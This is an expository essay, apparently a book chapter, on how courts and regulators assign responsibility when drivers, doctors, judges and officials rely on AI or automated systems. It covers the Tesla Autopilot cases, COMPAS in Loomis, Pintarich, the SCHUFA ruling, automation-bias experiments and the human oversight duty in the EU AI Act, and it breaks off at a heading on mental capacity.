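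### Less credit and the same blame

Courts blame lawyers for AI-written text about as much as they would for text the lawyers wrote themselves. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that this can be fair even if the same lawyers deserve little credit when the text is good. People earn credit through skill and effort, and a one-line request takes hardly any of either, but they can deserve blame just for failing to check something they could have checked.

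In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text. The writer had used no AI, a standard language model or a model trained on his own earlier work. People generally gave him more credit for good results from the personalised model than from the standard one, presumably because more of the work seemed to be his. Blame for harmful results did not differ significantly between the two models, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed him more when he had used either model than when he had written unaided.

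Carro and Lagnado's participants, by contrast, blamed a user much less when the AI system chose the crime. Unlike someone who can read a text before publishing it, that user had no chance to approve the method.

Writers' own feelings are less consistent. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler and colleagues (2024) had people produce postcards with help from a language model. Participants tended not to feel they owned the AI's text, but they still put their own names on it without mentioning the AI. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the wording. A person can therefore sign text she barely regards as hers, and she may be less inclined to check it as a result, even though a reader who sees only her name will assume she has checked it.

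## Drivers and doctors who rely on automated advice

A lawyer who uses ChatGPT has until the deadline to check a citation, but a driver whose car steers itself may have two seconds to notice that it is about to hit someone. He may also have stopped watching because the car has steered well for the past twenty minutes. A doctor usually has longer, but she may have to choose between her own reading of a scan and a program's reading without knowing which is right. Either of them is legally careless if they fall short of what a reasonable driver or doctor would do, so a court has to decide how far a reasonable person would trust the machine.

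### Kevin Aziz Riad and the end of the freeway

Early on 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a driver for a limousine service, was heading west towards Gardena, near Los Angeles, in a Tesla Model S. About twenty minutes earlier he had switched on Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. At Gardena the freeway becomes an ordinary street with traffic lights. The car carried on at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the two people in it, Gilberto Lopez and Maria Nieves.

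Prosecutors charged Riad in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. According to Krisher and Dazio (2022), he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in a partially automated car. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot, and prosecutors treated Riad as a driver who had run a red light at 74 mph.

The charge alleged gross negligence. In California, this means that the driver acted in a way that created a high risk of death or serious injury, and that a reasonable person would have known it. A moment's inattention is not enough. The driver need not have known of the risk himself, so the offence is closer to negligence in the *Model Penal Code* than to recklessness.

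In May 2022, a judge held a preliminary hearing to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. Courthouse News' *Judge orders trial in Tesla autopilot manslaughter case* describes testimony from Eloy Rubio-Blanco, a Tesla engineer who had examined the car's data. Riad had set the speed to 77 mph, then 78, then 75. His hands were on the wheel, so the car had not warned him to pay attention. Nothing indicated that he braked or steered before the impact.

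Riad's lawyer, Arthur Barens, argued that driving at 74 mph on a city street would have earned him a ticket if nobody had been hurt. Riad had not been drinking or taking drugs. The evidence that the light was red came from a witness, because the video was too blurred to be much use. The prosecutor, Brandy Chase, answered that anyone behind the wheel has to pay attention, and that Riad "did nothing". The judge sent the case to trial.

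The case against Riad never reached a jury because he pleaded no contest, which means he accepted the conviction without admitting guilt. Fortune (2023) reports that he could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but the judge gave him probation and he later had to pay $23,000 in restitution. CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail* gives the sentence as two years of probation, 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service, 100 hours of community service and a "hospital and morgue program".

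### Why Autopilot did not excuse him

Riad entered a plea instead of going to trial, so no court ruled on whether Autopilot had reduced his fault. His light sentence doesn't settle the question either, since it could also reflect his sobriety and his plea. But under the ordinary rules, he was unlikely to be acquitted because of Autopilot.

Engineers classify Autopilot as a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. If Riad thought that the car would stop for a red light, he made a mistake of fact, which under an objective standard helps his defense only if it was reasonable. A driver who has used the system for a while knows that it follows lanes and other cars, but has much less reason to assume that it will detect the end of a freeway.

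The best part of Riad's defence was that his hands were on the wheel, which was what the car checked for, and that it never warned him. For years Tesla judged attention by the turning force of the driver's hands, and some owners fooled the system by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. However, a driver can tell without an alarm whether he is looking at the road.

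He could also have said that he never decided to stop looking. People who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to lose concentration, and they do not choose when. A driver who falls asleep can be held responsible in law because he felt tired and should have pulled over. That reasoning works less well here, because a driver may feel alert even when he has stopped paying attention. The remaining basis for blame is his earlier decision to use Autopilot at night on a road that was about to change, which a jury might or might not have found grossly careless.

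Blaming Tesla would not have helped the Tesla driver much, because a criminal court does not divide guilt into shares. A defendant's conduct need only be a substantial cause of the death. If a badly designed system and an inattentive driver together kill two people, the driver can still be guilty of manslaughter. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that experts saw the charges as a warning that drivers who depend on such systems could face prosecution.

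### The case for blaming the maker

Some writers think this puts the blame in the wrong place. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. These writers argue that a company that sells a machine which does nearly all the driving, and requires a human to watch it constantly, is relying on people to do something they do badly. Automation bias is well known, so the resulting crashes are foreseeable, and the company is the only party that can redesign the machine.

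A prosecution in Arizona illustrates Elish's complaint. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit in the car and take over if necessary, had been streaming a television show on her phone, according to the police. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Watching the road was her whole job, which makes her lapse worse than an ordinary driver's, but Uber had designed the job and had her do it alone.

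US safety agencies have made similar criticisms of Tesla. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, advised carmakers to confine driver-assistance systems to suitable roads and improve how they detect that a driver has stopped paying attention. Tesla did not reply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, later found that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a high degree of control over the car, and that its name encouraged people to trust it too much. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to update the software.

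These findings are good reasons to hold Tesla responsible but weaker reasons to excuse Riad, because both can be at fault for the same crash. Civil courts, unlike criminal courts, can decide what share of the fault belongs to each.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone during a call to an airline to book a flight and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom allowed most of the case against Tesla to go to trial.

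| | Riad | McGee |
|---|---|---|
| Road | A freeway that turned into a city street | A mostly unlit two-lane country road, though the manual said to use automatic steering only on highways |
| Speed | About 74 mph, set through Autopilot | 62 mph, because he pressed the accelerator and overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 |
| Warnings from the car | None, because his hands were on the wheel | Five audible warnings on that trip, and one suspension of Autopilot |
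| Last seconds | No braking or steering | Reaching for his phone |
| Proceedings | Criminal conviction and probation | Settled with the victims, who went on to sue Tesla |

McGee looks the more careless of the two. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had suspended itself 23 times because he was not paying attention. Each time he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive, and he often did. He also admitted that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign.

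Those 23 "strikeouts" are evidence against both McGee and Tesla. Each was a warning to McGee that he was not watching the road properly, so he could hardly claim that his inattention surprised him. A prosecutor could use them to argue prior fault. But the car also recorded them, and Tesla kept letting him switch the system back on within moments. One of the victims' experts thought that disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced suspensions would have prevented the crash.

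Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause. The victims' experts had conceded that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot. Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes, and that the victims did not have to rule out every other possibility to reach a jury. McGee had testified that he expected the car to avoid a collision. There was evidence that Autopilot's design had made him complacent, and that Tesla could have reduced the danger by keeping the system off roads it was not built for.

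In August 2025 the jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) takes the verdict as a sign that blaming the driver may no longer work with juries. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, but that driver had been drinking and the victims were his passengers. The victims in McGee's crash, Benavides and Angulo, were standing beside a parked car.

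The percentages determined how much Tesla owed in compensation. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, and Tesla owed 33% of that, or $23.1 million. It owed Benavides's estate $19.5 million on the same basis. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. To award them, it had to find that Tesla was grossly negligent, which the judge defined as "a conscious disregard or indifference to the life, safety, or rights" of others (Hanson Bridgett (2025)). The charge against Riad also involved gross negligence, but under a different definition. California did not require Riad to have been aware of the danger, while the Florida instruction at least directed the jury's attention to what Tesla knew.

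Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is still pending.

Business groups support Tesla there. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that few cars in 2019 had cameras to monitor drivers or software to confine the system to suitable roads, so buyers would not have expected them. Braking for hazards outside the lane would have created another risk, since a car that stops for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind. The brief also warns that companies will abandon safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out another.

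The argument about braking is strong, but the victims did not rely on braking alone. They pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already could not be used on unsuitable roads, so the safeguard was available in 2019 even if it was not yet common. The Chamber's warning about incentives also leaves out that if drivers always bear the whole loss, a carmaker has less reason to discourage the inattention its own records reveal.

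The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Other cases tend to end before a jury hears them. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in which a car on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck and killed someone (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

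### Giving a tool part of the responsibility

The Florida jurors could assign a share of the fault to McGee or to Tesla, but not to the car. Without that restriction, people may assign some of it to the car itself. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 940 people to judge a driver who used a navigation aid. The aid was an AI assistant that spoke, an AI assistant that signalled by touch, or an ordinary instrument with no AI. The driver avoided an accident in only some versions.

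Participants firmly described all the aids as tools, but they held the AI assistants, unlike the ordinary instrument, partly responsible for what happened. This was true whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants also gave the assistant more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones, even though the driver made the final decision each time.

These two opinions are hard to reconcile, because people don't give a tool such as a hammer part of the credit for what they build with it. People may have meant only that the assistant helped cause the outcome, not that it was to blame. But Carro and Lagnado's readers, who rated cause and blame separately, gave an AI system substantial amounts of both. A judge might therefore need to tell jurors that any share of responsibility they give to "the AI" has to belong to some person or company. Otherwise, jurors may reduce the driver's share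 without increasing anyone else's.

The asymmetry between credit and blame should worry drivers more than carmakers. A driver shares the credit for accidents his assistant helps him avoid, but he gets most of the blame for any accident he does have.

### Immunity under the UK Automated Vehicles Act

The British Parliament has tried to settle the matter in advance with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. The Act separates cars that help a driver from cars that drive themselves. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

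While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" rather than the driver. She commits no offence through the way the car is driven, so she has a defence that Riad lacked if it speeds, runs a red light or kills a pedestrian. Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. Regulators can fine this company or suspend the car's authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it hides or misstates important safety information.

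Her immunity doesn't cover matters such as insurance, and she must still be fit to drive, so she can't use the car to get home drunk. The car can issue a "transition demand", a signal to take over within a set time. When that time runs out, she is legally the driver again, even if she hasn't touched the wheel.

This fits what psychologists know about attention better than the rule under which Riad was convicted. A Level 2 driver has to supervise continuously with almost nothing to do, whereas a user-in-charge may stop watching and only has to respond to a clear request to take over. Most of the difficulty is then in the handover. Somebody who has spent an hour reading may need longer than expected to work out why a lorry is blocking two lanes, and if she crashes just after the deadline, a court will have to judge her as a driver who has only just taken over.

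The Act would not have helped Riad, because Autopilot needed him to watch the road and so could not have qualified. But the Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself without supervision. This addresses the complaint about the name "Autopilot" without excusing the driver.

Under the scheme, there may be nobody to convict if an authorised car kills someone through an honest software error. Victims should still be compensated quickly, because a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested the immunity.

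### Mock jurors and the doctor who disagrees with the machine

Doctors have no such immunity. A doctor who uses an AI system still decides what to do, and the patient can sue her if the decision was negligent. Two experiments suggest how jurors might react.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and a doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story, and participants then assessed the doctor's liability.

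When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than doctors who rejected it. This is unsurprising, because rejecting the advice meant departing from normal practice as well as from the system's recommendation. When the system recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard treatment got no similar benefit. Participants seem to have cared both about whether the treatment was normal and about whether the doctor followed the system's advice, and a doctor who received unusual advice could not do both.

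In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but AI's role varied. Participants said whether she had met her duty of care, and those who said no were counted as siding with the patient.

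| What the participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how rarely it misses things | 34% | 56% |
| The AI flagged the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned how often its flags are wrong | 49% | 73% |

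Overruling a correct flag clearly made the radiologist look worse. When the AI had made the same mistake as her, she did not reliably look better than if she had used no AI, since the small differences could be due to chance. Telling participants the error rates helped her a good deal in the brain bleed case. It also appeared to help in the cancer case, but that difference could be due to chance.

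Participants in both experiments read a short story and answered alone, without the expert witnesses and group discussion that real jurors have. In a real malpractice case, the patient must also prove that the mistake caused the harm. The percentages are therefore a better guide to people's first reactions than to how many radiologists would lose in court.

### Following the machine and the standard of care

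A radiologist who read only these results would conclude that she should agree with every flag the software raises. Wrongly overruling a flag would put her in more legal trouble than if her hospital had never bought the software, while nobody sues over a flag that was correctly overruled.

Some invented figures illustrate the harm that would do. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a brain bleed. The program flags 38 scans and catches 19 of the bleeds, so half its flags are false. A radiologist who accepts every flag sends 19 healthy people for further tests or treatment, and she still has to find the one bleed the program missed. Neither experiment included a case like those of the 19 healthy people. Juries will seldom hear such cases either, because an unnecessary scan rarely leads to a lawsuit.

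Courts judge a doctor's treatment by professional standards, whether or not she agreed with a machine. In England, under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. American states vary, but their courts generally compare her with a competent doctor in the same field. On either test, a doctor who rejects strange advice and gives the usual treatment should be in a strong legal position. Tobia and colleagues' participants judged her less favorably than a court would.

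Bernstein and colleagues' participants had a better case. A flag is information, much like a colleague's remark that something looks odd in the left lobe. A competent radiologist would look again, and one who dismissed the flag without doing so would be careless, even if it was her five-hundredth that week. But if she looked again and still saw nothing, and most of her colleagues would have seen nothing too, the flag proves only that the program could detect the bleed. The program may have picked up a pattern that no human eye can see, in which case she was not negligent to miss it.

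So the sensible precaution is to take a second look and write down why she disagreed. The note would show a court that she had used her judgement, but it would count against her if her reasons were bad or if she had written the same short note for every flag she overruled.

The standard itself may change, however. If radiologists start accepting flags because they fear being sued, acceptance becomes the common practice, and a radiologist who relies on her own judgment will be departing from it. English law offers some protection against this, because the House of Lords held in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that a court can reject a professional practice that does not stand up to logical analysis. A hospital that told its staff to accept every flag could not defend the policy just by showing that other hospitals did the same.

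## Judges and officials who decide with a score or a program

A judge or tax officer has the legal power to decide and is expected to use it. If a judge adopts a risk score, or an officer sends a letter that a program wrote, the person affected may argue that the named decision-maker never made a decision. A radiologist who follows an AI system's advice doesn't face this argument, because nobody doubts that she treated the patient.

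### A secret risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that compares a defendant with other offenders and rates his risk from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

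Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treats its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret calculation, and that a score based on other people's behaviour denied him an individual sentence. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as how often police had arrested him, and could argue that the scores were wrong. They took his objection to the use of group data more seriously. A young, unemployed man who was first arrested at an early age and has broken the terms of his supervision can score high for risk of violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

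The court therefore restricted what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it when asking whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it must not determine the answer. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that:

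- the company keeps its method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
- its makers intended it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but distinguished two words that her colleagues had used interchangeably. In her view, a judge may "consider" a score, meaning weigh it with everything else, but may not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, and that the justices then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

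Under the law, the trial judge was thus supposed to reach the sentence by his own reasoning. The main evidence that he did was his statement, at a later hearing, that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But a judge who has already seen three high-risk scores can't easily know what he would have thought without them. The written warnings give him reasons to doubt the scores but no guidance on how far to discount them.

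### A tax letter that nobody had read

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with Pintarich and then typed details into a computer template, which generated a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

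Celantano had not read the letter before it went out. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered whether to cancel the interest. The office later refused to cancel most of it. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already decided in his favour.

All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would clear the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had sent the letter but had reached no conclusion about the interest, and even believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so large a sum. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority was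 persuaded by the reasoning in an earlier immigration case. In that case, however, nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, and the dispute was over when his decision became final.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Celantano had the authority, was handling this request and generated the letter on purpose. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong contents, signs it without checking and cannot later disown it.

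The majority admitted that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such mix-ups to be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, since agencies increasingly combine human and automated work. He also worried about the bank, which might not have lent the money if it had known the letter did not settle the debt.

Kerr has the better argument about fairness. The café owner who signed for a cigarette machine without reading the small print was still bound by it, but the tax office was not bound by its own letter because its officer had not read it. The majority's strongest ground is that Australian law allows the office to cancel interest only if it is satisfied that certain conditions are met, and nobody had considered them. Pintarich might have done better by arguing that the letter was a contract or a promise he had relied on, but his lawyers raised those arguments too late.

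Under the majority's test, there would also be no decision if a program cancelled a taxpayer's interest without any officer involved, because there would be no mental process. Parliament can prevent this by passing a law that treats the program's output as the agency's decision, and Kerr noted that some Australian statutes already do so.

### A credit score that counted as the decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and broadly described its method, but kept the weighting secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

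Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the view that Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, because it had only done a calculation. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

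The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The EU Court of Justice held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the decision. Otherwise OQ could not get an explanation from the bank, which did not know SCHUFA's reasoning, or require one from SCHUFA, which would not count as having decided anything.

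As a result, the law forbids this kind of scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give her side, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene.

The lender's staff make the decision themselves only if they give the application some real thought. The Court did not say how much. A bank whose staff phone low-scoring applicants and approve one in five of them would have a much better argument that people made its decisions than a bank whose staff just click "confirm".

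| Case | What the human had to do | Evidence that they did it | Result if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Reach a sentence for reasons that stand without the score | The reasons the judge gives in that case | The defendant can ask for a new sentence |
| Pintarich | Reach a conclusion on the request | What the officer was thinking at the time | No decision exists, whatever the letter appears to grant |
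| SCHUFA | Weigh the application as well as the score | How often the score settles the outcome | The score is the decision, and the rules on automated decisions apply |

The result can depend on whether a court looks at written reasons or at the pattern of decisions. A Wisconsin judge who imprisoned every defendant with a high score could satisfy the rule by writing down other reasons each time. A court that looked for a pattern, as in the SCHUFA case, would notice. But a pattern can also mislead, because a careful lender who studies every file will still agree with an accurate score most of the time.

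### Experiments on independent judgement

Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting wrong advice and counting how many people follow it. In a well-known early example, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, they missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they took it about two-thirds of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them showed that it was wrong.

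In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested something closer to the Loomis case by asking online workers to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants, with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They were equally poor at judging the algorithm's accuracy and their own, which is a reason for caution when a judge says a score made no difference. The scores also raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

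These participants were not professionals, but experience may not solve the problem. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending choices with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair. Discrimination shows up across hundreds of applicants and may be invisible in any one recommendation, so a human reviewer who sees one file at a time is a weak protection against it.

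Other research suggests that officials do not simply follow an algorithm's advice. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk assessment in randomly chosen bail cases. The assessments did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The algorithm's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, so the judge was right not to defer to them completely. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

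Attempts to help people think for themselves have had mixed results. Skitka's team found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. Adding a second person to the task did not help, but holding people accountable did, provided that they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that showing people an AI system's reasons made them more willing to accept its answers, including the wrong ones.

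The timing of advice seems to matter. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the guilt of defendants in a simulation, and wrong advice did more damage when they saw it before forming their own view. A court could guard against this with little extra work by having the judge write down a provisional sentence before opening the risk report. The effort of disagreeing matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. An agency that requires written justification for every override but not for agreement may be encouraging its staff to agree.

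### The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias and puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include programs for assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, predicting reoffending and helping judges to apply the law. Programs like COMPAS and SCHUFA's scoring could therefore count as high-risk. The template that produced Pintarich's letter probably would not, because it seems to have been ordinary software that filled in a form.

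Under *Article 14*, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

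The AI Act requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that overseers actually resist bad advice. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments support their argument. A warning on the screen will do little to help an official who has forty files to clear before lunch, and the provider does not control her workload.

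The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force a week earlier and postponed it without changing the wording of Article 14. The duty will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the stand-alone systems include those used in the administration of justice.

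Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the duty unless their makers significantly change the design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court that buys a risk tool in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before Article 14 applies, provided the design doesn't change significantly. Lenders and credit agencies must already follow the SCHUFA ruling, although amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when White & Case wrote.

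An official's state of mind may become easier to prove once the duty applies. If her employer has trained her on a system's known weaknesses and she relies on an output with exactly that kind of error, she will find it hard to claim that she had no reason to check it.

### Decisions that courts have thrown out

In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a criminal conviction because the trial judge had left in the judgment a chatbot's remark offering a rewritten passage ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges could not tell how much of the reasoning was his, and they ordered a new trial before a different judge. As in Pintarich, the objection was that the decision-maker might never have done the required thinking, but here the ruling helped the person affected by the decision.

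The same month, the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment against the company KMG Wires because the tax officer had relied on three court decisions that did not exist. The judges said that officials with this kind of power must check what a system produces and not trust it blindly. They sent the case back for a fresh assessment.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared and the trial judge had signed. The order cited two non-existent cases, probably invented by AI. The court also fined the lawyer $2,500.

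The Indian and American courts did not need to know what the officer or the judge had been thinking, because an order that relies on nonexistent cases is defective however carefully its author considered it. This test is more practical than the one in Pintarich because anyone can look up a citation, but it catches only visible mistakes. If the chatbot in Esquel had written the same passage without the stray remark, the conviction might well have stood.

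Overturning a decision also does not settle who should be blamed for it. Two US federal judges withdrew error-filled orders in July 2025 and later told a senator that a law clerk in one office had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and an intern in the other had used ChatGPT. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

### Who should answer for following the program

Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, which critics of Tesla apply to drivers, fits junior officials at least as well. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation. In one of her examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, investigators and the press blamed the operators, who had missed an open valve. But the light on their panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close,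 not that it had closed.

A benefits officer might handle sixty cases a day, which leaves eight minutes for each. A program recommends stopping a man's payments. She can override it only if she writes a justification, and her manager counts overrides. She accepts the recommendation, which is wrong, and the man loses his flat. On Elish's view, the agency has set up the work so that the program makes the decisions and the officer takes the blame. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot supervise the algorithms as the policies expect. He also thought the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, and he would require an agency to show that oversight works before it uses a system.

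The reply is that an official who may override a program must answer for failing to do so. The man was entitled to a human decision, and that right means little if the official can say she only followed the program. Excusing her would also reward the least attentive officials, since those who never open a file can say they did not know what was in it. Skitka's findings on accountability lend this some support, because people made fewer mistakes when they expected to answer for their accuracy.

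But accountability can improve a decision only if the official has the means to make a better one. If a hospital letter in the man's file explained why he had missed his appointment, eight minutes was enough to find it, and the officer was careless not to look. If the program had matched him with another man of the same name in a database she could not open, she could not have discovered the mistake, and the fault lies with the agency that bought the program and set her quota. Loomis's judge had far more control than she did. He could read the whole record, hear both sides and reject the score without permission, so he would have had no good excuse for letting it decide the sentence.

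## Memory aids and the test of mental capacity

A court can cancel an official's decision and send it back if she let a program do her thinking, but people with failing memories can face doubts about their thinking before they have decided anything. If they lack mental capacity, someone else may decide for them, so it matters whether they can use a device to help them pass the test of capacity. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets that test. The result also affects who is responsible for the outcome. A woman with capacity can sell her house on bad terms and bear the loss, but if she lacks capacity, someone with legal authority over her property must decide in her best interests.

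### The statutory test

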